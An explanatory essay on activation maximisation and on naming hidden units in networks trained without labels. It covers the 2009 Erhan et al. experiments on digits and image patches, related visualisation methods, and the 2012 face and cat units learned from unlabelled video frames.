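# Activation maximisation and the naming of hidden units in networks trained without labels

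## Hidden units, unlabelled training and the problem of naming

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what a single unit in a trained neural network responds to. It searches for the input, usually an image, that makes the unit's output as large as possible, and treats the result as a picture of what the unit detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method under that name and tried it on networks that had learned from images without labels. Training without labels gives the units no names, so anyone who looks at the picture and calls the unit a "cat detector" is supplying the name themselves, and it takes some care to work out when that name is justified.

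The idea behind activation maximisation comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images while an electrode recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. Later recordings found cells that fired for faces, and even for a particular actress, Halle Berry. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximisation as the machine version of this search for a cell's "preferred stimulus". The machine version has a large advantage because a researcher knows every connection strength in an artificial network and can calculate which change to the image would raise the response, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could only try the images they had thought to prepare.

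### Units, weights and two kinds of gradient

A network is a stack of layers, and a layer is a collection of units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number, its activation. In the first layer the incoming numbers are pixel brightnesses. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a test bed for decades, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a first-layer unit receives 784 numbers. The unit has a weight for each of them. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple curve. For the 2009 networks the whole layer fits in one line:

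$$h(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(b + Wx), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here x is the image as a list of pixels, W is a table with one row of weights per unit, and b holds the biases. The sigmoid turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Many later networks use a simpler function, the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each later layer does the same thing with the previous layer's activations as its input. Units between the input and the final output are called hidden units. Convolutional networks repeat each unit at every position of the image with the same small set of weights, and "unit" often means the whole set of copies, called a channel.

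A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how fast some quantity would change if that number increased slightly. In training, the quantity is the error and the adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each training step runs an example through the network, measures the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

$$\text{weights} \leftarrow \text{weights} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial\, \text{error}}{\partial\, \text{weights}}$$

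Activation maximisation leaves the weights frozen and adjusts the image instead.

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial\, \text{activation}}{\partial x}$$

The small number ε sets the step size. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two procedures are nearly the same, but differ in what changes and what stays fixed. For a digit image, the input gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel, each showing whether to brighten or darken that pixel.

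### Why only the first layer is easy to read

Finding the image that most activates a first-layer unit requires no search. Before the sigmoid, the unit computes w·x + b, where x is the image and w is the unit's row of weights. The gradient of that sum with respect to the image is w for every image. So among all images of the same overall strength (their length as vectors), the one that activates the unit most points in the same direction as w. Arranging the 784 weights in a 28 by 28 grid, with positive weights light and negative ones dark, shows this image.

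Such pictures are called filters, and they were already common in the literature by 2009. They tend to look like pen strokes for digits and like edges for patches of natural photographs. More exactly, the edges tend to look like Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade towards the sides.

A second-layer unit's weights attach to first-layer units instead of pixels, so there is no grid to lay them out on. Adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight to the second-layer unit, sometimes gives a fair picture of the unit, but it can also fail completely. Suppose one first-layer unit has the filter w, an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right, and another has −w, the same edge with light and dark swapped. Both use the ReLU with no bias, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs with equal weight. The sum of the filters is w − w = 0, a blank grey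 square, but the unit still detects edges of both kinds, because its activation is |w·x|, which is large for either.

What went wrong is that the sum skipped the curve between the layers. Erhan and colleagues work out what the curve does to the gradient. For a second-layer unit with weights v₁, v₂, … on sigmoid units whose filters are w₁, w₂, …, the input gradient is

$$\sum_k v_k \, s_k (1 - s_k)\, w_k$$

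where s_k is the current activation of first-layer unit k. Without the factor s_k(1 − s_k) this would be the plain weighted sum of filters. With it, each filter counts for more or less depending on the image that is in the network at that moment. A first-layer unit stuck near 0 or 1 contributes almost nothing. The direction of steepest increase therefore changes as the image changes, and there is no way to read the best image off the weights. One has to take a step, recompute the gradient and take another, which is what activation maximisation does.

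### Training without labels

In supervised training, a person has labelled each image, for example as a 3, and the error measures how far the network's answer is from that label. Unsupervised training has no labels, so the target has to come from somewhere else.

An autoencoder uses the input image itself as the target. Its encoder h turns the image x into a code (the activations of a layer of hidden units), and its decoder g turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both until g(h(x)) ≈ x for the training images. A network with at least as many code units as pixels could learn to copy its input, which would eliminate the error without the hidden units learning anything about the images. Copying can be prevented by using a narrower code or by adding a sparsity penalty, which keeps most code units inactive for any one image.

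Another remedy is the denoising autoencoder, which receives a corrupted image and has to return the clean one, so copying no longer works. Erhan and colleagues corrupted images by setting randomly chosen pixels to 0 or 1 at random. To restore those pixels, the network has to use regularities in the data, such as the continuity of pen strokes. Once the autoencoder is trained, its code becomes the input to a second one, whose code becomes the input to a third. The result is a stacked denoising autoencoder, one of the two kinds of network in the 2009 paper.

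The other kind starts from the restricted Boltzmann machine, which does a similar job using probability. It has a layer of visible units for the pixels and a layer of hidden units. Connections run between the layers, with the same weight in both directions, and the hidden units are not connected to one another. Each unit is randomly on or off, and the sigmoid formula gives the probability that it is on. Because the weights work both ways, the machine can also run from the hidden layer to the visible layer to generate images. Training compares how often a visible unit and a hidden unit are on together when the visible layer holds a real image with how often they are on together after the machine has run freely for a step or so. The weight between them goes up if they are on together more often with the real image, and down if they are on together more often after the free run. Over time, the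 machine comes to generate images that resemble the data.

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) stacked these machines into what they called a deep belief network. They trained the bottom machine on pixels, froze it, and trained the next one on its hidden activations. Their digit network had 3,000 unnamed hidden units, in layers of 500, 500 and 2,000, and ten named label units connected to the top. It got 1.25% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits wrong, compared with 1.5% for the best ordinary networks that weren't hand-tailored to the task.

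### Why people trained networks this way

Until then, deep networks had mostly been a disappointment. If training began from random weights, a network with several hidden layers often did worse than one with a single layer. In 2007 Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, measured how much the unlabelled stage helped. A network with three hidden layers and a random start made 2.4% errors on the MNIST test set, against 1.9% for a shallow one. When they first trained each layer as an autoencoder, and only then used labels to adjust the whole network, the error fell to 1.4%. With restricted Boltzmann machines it fell to 1.2%. Pre-training each layer *with* labels did less well, at 2.0%. (The worry about copying turned out to be smaller than it looks on paper, since their plain autoencoders generalised well even when the layers did not get narrower.)

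This is decent evidence that hidden units can pick up something relevant to digits before training uses any labels. It doesn't show that any single unit corresponds to a digit, because the information could be spread over hundreds of them. The benefit also depends on the task. Bengio and colleagues tried to predict returns on cotton futures, where the patterns in the inputs are less related to the answer. Their best set-up with unlabelled pre-training had an error of 35.8%, which fell to 31.4% when they also used the answer to train the first layer. Digits are an easy case because the classes are already well separated in the images. An unlabelled network is unlikely to form a unit for a category that leaves little trace in the statistics of the data.

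For a few years, unsupervised pre-training was standard. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues noted in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010) that the best supervised results of the time involved an unsupervised stage. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet's large collection of hand-labelled photographs, beat every earlier method in the ImageNet recognition contest, and researchers' attention shifted to training with labels.

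Unlabelled training came back under the name of self-supervised learning. A current example is Meta's DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues describe in *DINOv3* (2025). It has 6.7 billion parameters, and the core of its training data is 1,689 million images that an automatic procedure selected from some 17 billion on Instagram. The network learns to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture and to fill in missing patches by predicting its own internal representation of them instead of their pixels. Siméoni and colleagues remark that reconstructing missing regions is a form of denoising autoencoding, so DINOv3 is related to the 2009 networks.

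Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that human choices still enter unlabelled training through the selection of images, because a photographer centres the object and someone compiling a dataset decides which objects belong in it. In DINOv3, for example, one tenth of the training uses batches drawn only from ImageNet. The labels are discarded, but people assembled ImageNet around a list of named classes. If a unit in such a network follows "dog", part of the explanation may be that people searched for dog pictures.

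### What drives a unit, and what it stands for

Which input drives a hidden unit is a separate question from which semantic class (a category that people have a word for) the unit stands for, if any. It is easy to answer one question and believe that both are answered.

Activation maximisation is meant to show what drives a hidden unit. It requires the network's weights but no labels or words. The resulting image is causal evidence, since each change to it was chosen because it raised the unit's activation.

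Calling a unit a "cat unit" implies that, across all images, its activation is high for cats in general and low for other things. For the output unit of a classifier, the labels determine the name. Training raised the "volcano" unit's activation on photographs that people had labelled "volcano" and lowered it on the rest. The unit may detect volcanoes poorly, but we know that it was trained to detect them. Hidden units have no assigned category, and in a network trained without labels, no unit has one. Such a unit is identified only by its position in a list, which is arbitrary.

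Suppose the synthetic image that most strongly activates a hidden unit shows pointed ears and whiskers. The unit might respond to cats, to both cats and foxes, or to a fur texture that appears mostly on cats in the training photographs. The image is compatible with all three. Choosing between them requires measuring the unit's activations on many other images and knowing what those images show, so labelled examples are still needed to name the unit.

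The photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not be enough to identify what it detects. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the picture alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

The problem of naming remains in better networks. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) uses a small version of DINOv3, which turns an image into 384 numbers, and adjusts pixels by gradient until those numbers, taken as a vector, point in a chosen direction. Two of the resulting images are captioned "Corn kernels" and "Triumphal Arch". The captions may well be apt, but the words could not have come from the network, which was trained on images alone.

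*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes an unusually full case that certain units in InceptionV1, a photograph classifier, are curve detectors. Synthetic images generated to activate these units show curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves also activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly. As a curve is rotated, one unit gradually stops responding and another, tuned to the next orientation, takes over. The remaining arguments concern the connections between units. The incoming weights implement a way of detecting curves, later units use the output to detect circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original.

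Olah and colleagues concede that even this evidence doesn't rule out some rare other stimulus that also activates the unit. For a more complex unit, such as one for dog heads, they consider the synthetic image and dataset photographs together already quite a strong argument that the unit detects what its name suggests. Sceptics doubt that such units track objects at all, and the dispute is hard to settle partly because people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

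### Units with several meanings

Sometimes no single name could be right. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. Such a unit is called polysemantic. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that the network represents more things than it has units, so it spreads each one over several units and every unit has several roles. Many researchers therefore now study directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer, instead of single units. To find useful directions, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of elements, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 units in a language model into more than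 4,000 features. These features still have no names when training ends, and sparsity does not guarantee that a person can make sense of them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the standard measures of how interpretable such features are in image models and found that the measures do not correlate with one another.

The term "sparse autoencoder" has two meanings that can be confused. The 2012 network famous for its cat unit was a sparse autoencoder in the older sense. It learned to reconstruct unlabelled video frames, with a penalty that kept most of its hidden units inactive, and the cat unit was one of its own units. A modern sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of another, already trained network, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and its features describe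 that other network.

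## The 2009 experiments on handwritten digits and image patches

The simplest way to find out what a hidden unit responds to is to run a whole dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activation. Erhan and colleagues started from this idea and saw two problems with it. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them into one description, and, as with the bird on the branch, it is hard to tell which part of an image the unit responds to. But the search didn't have to stay within the dataset. Any setting of the pixels is a possible input, so they searched among all of them:

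$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, θ stands for the trained weights and biases, which stay fixed, and x* is the image that maximises the activation. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ requires every candidate image to have the same norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values).

Unless the length of the image is fixed, there is often no image that maximises a unit's activation. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b, so if w·x is positive, scaling up the image increases it without limit. With the length fixed, only the image's pattern can vary. Erhan and colleagues set the length, ρ, to the average length of the images in the dataset.

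In the 2009 experiments, "activation" means the sum that enters a unit before the sigmoid is applied, whereas the word usually refers to the unit's output. The sigmoid always rises, so the same image maximises both, but the sum still has a useful slope where the sigmoid has flattened out.

### The search, step by step

For each unit the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fill an image with random pixels, each one equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
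2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient.
4. Multiply the whole image by whatever factor brings its length back to ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.
6. Do all of this from nine different random images, and keep the result with the highest activation.

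The restarts are needed because gradient ascent only climbs to a nearby peak, and the activation of a unit deep in a network could have many peaks. If the nine results differ, one can average them, keep the best, or display them all. The procedure also needs a step size, but this was easy to choose because one value worked best for all the units in a layer. The procedure uses only the gradient, so it applies to any network whose gradient can be computed.

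Step 4 fixes the length of the image but lets individual pixels fall below 0 or rise above 1. For the digits, Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 and got worse results. Their pictures therefore contain negative values, which they print as black, with grey for zero and white for positive values. These pictures can be read like first-layer filters, but they could not be scans of real digits.

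### A unit with two pixels

A tiny network is enough to show what the search does. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and each of two first-layer units looks at one of them (so W is the identity matrix). A second-layer unit attaches to these with weights v = (2, 1). Its activation is

$$h(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wx) = 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1) + \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_2)$$

Let ρ be 1, so that the candidates form a circle of radius 1.

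The two first-layer filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding them with weights 2 and 1 gives (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling to length 1. At the origin, the gradient is (0.5, 0.25), which points in the same direction because both sigmoids have a slope of ¼ there.

On the circle the slopes are no longer equal. At (0.89, 0.45) the first sigmoid has a slope of 0.206 and the second a slope of 0.238. The first unit is closer to its ceiling, so extra brightness in its pixel raises its output less. The gradient is now (0.41, 0.24), which leans further towards the second pixel than the image does, so the search moves that way. It stops near (0.87, 0.49), where the gradient points straight out from the circle and no movement along the circle can raise the activation.

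The search starts from the random image (0.3, 0.9) with a step size of 1. The first four rounds of stepping and rescaling give (0.58, 0.81), (0.71, 0.70), (0.78, 0.63) and (0.82, 0.58). After about a dozen rounds, the image has settled near the maximum.

The activation is 2.0303 at the maximum and 2.0296 at the rescaled sum of filters, so the sum is a good approximation here. The gap grows with the strength of the image. If ρ is 5 instead of 1, the best direction is about (0.76, 0.65), well away from (0.89, 0.45), because the first unit is far into its flat region and most of the remaining gain comes from the second.

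While the first-layer units are far from saturation, their slopes are all about the same, and activation maximisation gives roughly the same picture as adding up the filters. As some units saturate, the two methods' pictures start to differ.

### Optimal stimuli in vision science

Researchers modelling the visual cortex already knew about the role of the image's strength. In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) looked for the "optimal stimulus" of units that compute a quadratic function of the image, ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c, learned from unlabelled image sequences. They also fixed the length of the stimulus, at the average of the inputs, and in almost all cases the optimum looked like a Gabor filter, in agreement with recordings from real cells. They point out that a very weak optimal stimulus resembles f, because the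 linear term dominates, while a very strong one depends mainly on H. The kind of constraint also matters, because a striped pattern can spread without fading if its contrast is fixed, but has to get fainter as it spreads if its length is fixed.

Berkes and Wiskott also warned that the optimal stimulus may lie in a region of image space that real inputs hardly ever reach. Other stimuli then drive the unit far more often and may describe it better. An activation far outside the unit's normal range is a sign of this problem. The warning applies to the 2009 pictures too. Berkes and Wiskott also studied how the response changed around the optimum, which a single picture of it doesn't show, by moving away in the directions where the response fell most slowly. For one unit, shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle left 99.6% of the response, while rotating them reduced it to below 80%.

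Linden and Kindermann (1989) had already searched over a network's inputs in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They adjusted an input step by step until the network's output approached a chosen target, and noted that the result depended on the starting point. Physiologists had also tried hill-climbing on living cells. The review *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes early work on the frog's visual system that made random changes to a stimulus and tracked which ones went with a higher firing rate, since a living cell provides no gradient. Erhan and colleagues cite none of this work and describe activation maximisation as new to the best of their knowledge. Their contribution was to apply the search to the hidden units of deep networks and compare it with other ways of visualising them.

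### Adding up filters

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) used one of those other ways, the weighted sum, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They trained a deep belief network with a sparsity penalty on 14 by 14 pixel patches of natural photographs, then drew each second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. Most of the weights were close to zero, so each picture came mostly from a few strongly weighted filters. Some units combined edges along the same line, and others combined edges that meet at a corner.

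Lee and colleagues then tested the units with a large set of angles that two physiologists, Ito and Komatsu, had shown to macaque monkeys while recording from the visual area V2. Among the second-layer units, 17% responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the monkeys' cells. In a network without the sparsity penalty, only 2% did. This is better evidence for the name "corner unit" than the picture alone, because the experimenters knew what each stimulus was and measured the response to all of them.

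Erhan and colleagues describe weaknesses in the pictures themselves. There is no principled way to decide how many filters to include, and they call their own choice of 100 for the comparison subjective. Keeping only the few filters with the strongest connections can mislead, since it ignores all the other connections. The sum also ignores the nonlinearity between the layers.

### Holding one unit on

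The second rival method works only for networks that can generate images, such as deep belief networks. With their digit network of 2006, Hinton and colleagues had generated varied examples of a chosen digit by holding on the label unit for that digit, one of ten. The top two layers updated each other in turn, 1,000 times between samples, and each sample then passed down through the lower layers to become an image.

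Erhan and colleagues did the same with hidden units. To examine a unit in layer j, they kept only the first j layers, fixed the unit at 1, and left all the others free. Layers j − 1 and j then updated each other in turn. Every 100 rounds, they passed the state down to the pixels and recorded an image. One can look at these samples individually or average them to estimate the expected image when the unit is on, E[x | h_ij = 1].

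This method has almost nothing to tune except the number of samples. However, the random process can get stuck among similar images and miss others that are just as compatible with the unit being on. The method also can't be applied to the stacked autoencoders.

### When sampling and maximisation agree

In a deep belief network, the unit's sigmoid output approximates the probability that the unit is on, given the image. Maximising its activation therefore amounts, approximately, to finding the image x with the highest p(h = 1 | x), where h is the unit. Sampling draws images from the reverse distribution, p(x | h = 1). Bayes' rule connects the two:

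$$p(h=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h=1)\; p(h=1)}{p(x)}$$

Erhan and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the network generates only one image, x⁺, whenever the unit is on. The average of the samples is then x⁺. The right-hand side of the formula is zero for every other image, so its maximum is also at x⁺, and the two methods agree exactly. They should still agree closely if p(x | h = 1) is concentrated enough around x⁺ compared with p(x), the overall probability of the image.

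Maximisation and sampling can disagree. In the same formula, p(h = 1) is constant across images, so maximisation ranks images by p(x | h = 1) / p(x), whereas sampling depends only on p(x | h = 1). Dividing by p(x) makes maximisation favour rare images more than sampling does.

Suppose a unit is on 10% of the time. An ordinary handwritten 3 makes up 2% of all the images the network generates, and 10% of those it generates with the unit on. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unit is on for this image is 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.02 = 0.5. An isolated hook, like the upper half of a 3, makes up only 0.01% of all images and 0.09% of those with the unit on. The probability for the hook is 0.0009 × 0.10 / 0.0001 = 0.9. Activation maximisation would therefore choose the hook, even though sampling with the unit on would produce the 3 about a hundred times as often.

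Erhan and colleagues saw a difference of this kind. Their samples and averages tended to look like training examples, while the images from activation maximisation looked more like parts of images. They suggest that the parts may be the more accurate description of the unit, because a sampled image also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about samples. A network trained on digits will produce digit-like images with almost any unit held on, so a sample that looks like a 3 is weak evidence that the unit has anything to do with 3s in particular. (Later methods brought p(x) back into the search, as an image prior, to get recognisable pictures.)

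### The networks and their data

For digits, Erhan and colleagues used 2.5 million images of 28 by 28 pixels, which a program made by randomly stretching and bending MNIST digits. For natural images, they used 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from whitened photographs. Whitening removes the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness. They trained a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder on each dataset and looked at units in all three hidden layers.

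The digit pictures come from networks trained without labels, but labels influenced them indirectly. For the digit networks, Erhan and colleagues chose the number of units in each layer, the learning rate and the amount of noise that gave the fewest classification errors after subsequent supervised training. They reasoned, sensibly, that digits offer an objective criterion for comparing networks, but this meant they examined the unlabelled networks best suited to telling digits apart. The natural image patches had no classes, so there they chose the settings by how well the network reconstructed its input.

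### What the searches found

Most of the nine random starts led the search to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This result surprised the researchers most, because they had expected many separate peaks in the third layer, where the activation passes through several curved functions. They write that either they had been consistently lucky or a unit's activation tends to have a single main peak on data of this kind.

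The random starting images were, however, broadly similar to one another. Every pixel began between 0 and 1, so the images shared a large component of uniform grey. With 784 pixels, the angle between two such images is nearly always close to 41 degrees, whereas two unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. The agreement shows that searches from a wide region reach the same peak, but they could have missed a second peak in a very different direction.

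Agreement among restarts also does not show that a unit responds to only one kind of image. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that random restarts often converge to similar images in later networks too, and treat this as a shortcoming. A unit can respond strongly to several kinds of image, and repeated searches may keep returning the same one. Their example is a face unit that responds to both human and lion faces.

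Erhan and colleagues also tested whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed the best pattern for each unit back into the network and recorded how the units responded, after rescaling to discount those that respond to nearly everything. The strongest responses came mostly from the units the patterns were made for. The search does not guarantee this, because it raises one unit's activation without holding the others down. Nguyen and colleagues note that in a photograph classifier, an image made for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit too. Because the test compares only synthetic patterns, it shows that the units differ in what activates them most, but not how each one responds to real digits.

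The pictures became more complex from layer to layer. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced what Erhan and colleagues call "pseudo-digits", shapes that resemble digits but aren't quite digits. On the natural patches, second-layer units of the deep belief network produced gratings (parallel stripes) as well as Gabor-like patterns, and the patterns from the autoencoder's second and third layers included corners. Some units also reminded the researchers of complex cells, which respond to stripes at a certain orientation even when the stripes shift. One picture per unit can hardly establish this resemblance, since it shows the stripes in only one position.

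Activation maximisation also changed the researchers' opinion of the deep belief network trained on image patches. Its first-layer filters looked poor, without the tidy local edges that the autoencoder had learned, and judging by those alone, they might have dismissed it as a bad model of natural images. After seeing the pictures of its second and third layers, they decided that it was learning something interesting. Using activation maximisation in this way doesn't require naming any unit.

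### Comparing the methods, and larger patches

Erhan and colleagues compared all three methods on the second layer of the deep belief networks. For the patches, each unit's samples mostly repeated one pattern. For the digits, each unit had one or two typical patterns, and the average of its samples looked like a digit or two digits superimposed. Activation maximisation gave the sharpest patterns, and the weighted sums seemed to show only parts of them.

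They preferred activation maximisation but say they had no objective measure for comparing the methods. A sharper picture isn't necessarily more accurate, since a blurred average could better represent a unit that responds to a broad range of shapes. Measuring how strongly each picture activates the unit would be easiest, but it would favour activation maximisation, which selects its picture by that measure. A fair test needs to compare how much the pictures help with some other task, such as predicting the unit's response to new images.

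The method failed on slightly larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where the search no longer converged to a single optimum. Sampling also failed, because the samples for one unit fell into many different groups and their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the data, and suspect that the methods had worked earlier because digits and small patches are simple. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, since a 20 by 20 patch has 400 of them and a digit image has 784, but a larger patch of a photograph also contains more kinds of things.

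They doubted that a unit in a higher layer would still have a simple representation as images grew larger, although they hoped that convolutional networks would help. The search may also have been working properly at 20 by 20 pixels, and the units may have responded to several different patterns. In that case, the mistake was to expect one picture per unit, and a better search would not correct it.

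### Digit-like pictures without digit classes

In the 2009 experiments, Erhan and colleagues did not assign a digit class to any unit, for example by calling it a detector of 3s. The term "pseudo-digit" describes how a picture looks to a person. They note that both activation maximisation and sampling leave interpretation to people, who must decide which examples fit the features that activation maximisation produces, or which features are shared by the examples that sampling produces.

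Erhan and colleagues used bolder language a year later, in their 2010 study of unsupervised pre-training. They applied activation maximisation to a deep belief network trained on the same kind of deformed digits, and wrote that first-layer units seem to encode strokes, that second-layer units seem to detect parts of digits, and that the top layer detects "entire digits". Further training with labels made little visible difference to the pictures, even after 7.5 million updates, though the third layer changed more than the first. When they skipped the unsupervised stage and trained a network with labels from a random start, the pictures of its second and third layers were harder to interpret.

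This suggests that the digit-like patterns formed before the network had seen any labels. The finding is real evidence of what drives the units, though people judged the likeness by eye. It doesn't establish that a unit detects a particular digit, since a picture that resembles a 3 might belong to a unit that responds to any digit with a curve at the upper right, including many 2s, 8s and 9s. The 2010 paper concedes that one image can't fully describe a unit, because it leaves out the other patterns that make the unit highly active or highly inactive.

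Neither paper reports how often each third-layer unit responded to 3s and how often to the other nine classes. This missing evidence would have been easy to collect by running the test digits through the network, because every MNIST image has a label.

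## The face and cat units learned from unlabelled video frames

The digit experiments did not measure how each unit responded to images of known classes. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) measured this for a much larger network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One unit responded more strongly to human faces than to other things, another to cat faces, and a third to human bodies.

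The idea for the experiment came from neuroscience. A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother, however she appears. The cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term around 1969, and people at first used it mostly as a joke or as a contrast to the rival view that the brain represents each thing by a pattern across many cells. Recordings of cells that fired for faces or for Halle Berry later made the idea more respectable. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether such a unit could form from unlabelled images alone. If it could, they argued, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

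### Three stages of filtering, pooling and normalisation

The training set held one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million videos. To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran a ready-made face detector from the software library OpenCV on 100,000 random patches of these frames. It flagged fewer than 3% of them.

The network, a sparse autoencoder in the older sense, had three identical stages of three layers each.

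The first layer of a stage does the filtering. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs within an 18-by-18-pixel window.

Each unit in the second layer pools a 5 by 5 neighbourhood of filter units by taking the square root of the sum of their squared outputs (L2 pooling). Suppose two filters in a neighbourhood detect the same stripe at slightly different positions and output 3 and 4, while the rest output 0. The pooled output is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the stripe moves a little and the outputs become 4 and 3, the pooled output is still 5. Squaring also removes the sign, so an edge counts the same when light and dark swap sides.

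The third layer, local contrast normalisation, subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring units from each unit, then divides by the neighbours' overall strength. The result, which can be negative, shows how far a unit stands out from its surroundings.

Unlike a convolutional network, this one had separate weights for each position in the image. That is partly why it had a billion weights, when other large networks of the time had about 10 million. Because of the separate weights, the network had no built-in tolerance to movement beyond its small pooling neighbourhoods. If a unit near the top responds to a face in several positions, training must have produced much of that tolerance.

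In each stage, training adjusted only the filters, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \left\| W_2 W_1^{T} x^{(i)} - x^{(i)} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j \left(W_1^{T} x^{(i)}\right)^2} \right)$$

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th input to the stage, W₁ holds the encoding weights and W₂ the decoding weights. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the outputs of the pooling units. H_j holds the fixed weights that select the filters in pool j, ε is a small constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.1.

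Because the penalty applies to pools rather than single filters, it also affects which filters come to share a pool. Two filters with outputs 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they are in the same pool, but 7 if they are in separate pools. Training therefore favours pools whose filters tend to be active on the same images, which makes the pooled units tolerant of small changes.

Le and colleagues trained all three stages together on 1,000 machines for three days. Nothing in the objective refers to faces, cats or any other class.

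### How one unit became the face unit

Le and colleagues used labels only after training, when they scored every unit in the network on 37,000 test images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, and the other 23,974 were "distractors" drawn at random from ImageNet.

1. Run all the test images through the network and note the unit's lowest and highest activation.
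2. Place 20 equally spaced thresholds between these two values.
3. For each threshold, treat every image above it as a "face" and every image below it as "not a face", and work out the percentage of correct answers.
4. Keep the best of the 20 percentages as the unit's score.

The unit with the highest score became the face unit. The labels determined which unit to look at, where to put its threshold and what to call it, but they had no influence on its weights.

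The face unit classified 81.7% of the test images correctly. Answering "no" to every image would have scored 64.8%, because distractors made up that share of the test set. Le and colleagues repeated the procedure with cat faces and human bodies, keeping the same proportion of distractors, and compared the results with several baselines.

| Percentage of correct answers | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
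|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit of the untrained network | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best unit of the full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

One of the paper's tables gives slightly different figures, 74.6% for cats and 76.8% for bodies, but the difference is too small to matter. Ordinary deep autoencoders trained with the same computing power reached 72.3% on faces with three layers and 70.9% with six.

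The linear filters are a fairly demanding baseline. Le and colleagues explain in a separate *Appendix* (2012) that each filter was a patch cut at random from the training images, which they compared with every test image for similarity. The best of the 100,000 patches could well have been a picture of a face, so the face unit beat something like the best single template by 7.7 points.

### Hits and false alarms

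An accuracy of 81.7% doesn't show how many faces the unit found. On 37,000 images it amounts to 30,229 correct answers, which are the faces above the threshold (hits) plus the distractors below it. If H is the number of hits and F the number of distractors above the threshold (false alarms), then

$$H + (23{,}974 - F) = 30{,}229, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H - F = 6{,}255$$

Many combinations of missed faces and false alarms fit this result. The unit could have detected 6,255 faces, or 48% of them, with no false alarms. It could also have detected all 13,026 and misclassified 6,771 distractors as faces. Le and colleagues don't give the split, but they report that faces tended to fall above a threshold of zero and distractors below it, so the true figures are probably well inside these extremes.

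The range is wider for the cat unit. Its test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 distractors, and 74.8% accuracy means hits outnumbered false alarms by about 2,840. The unit may have detected as few as 28% of the cats. If it detected all of them, it also misclassified 39% of the distractors as cats.

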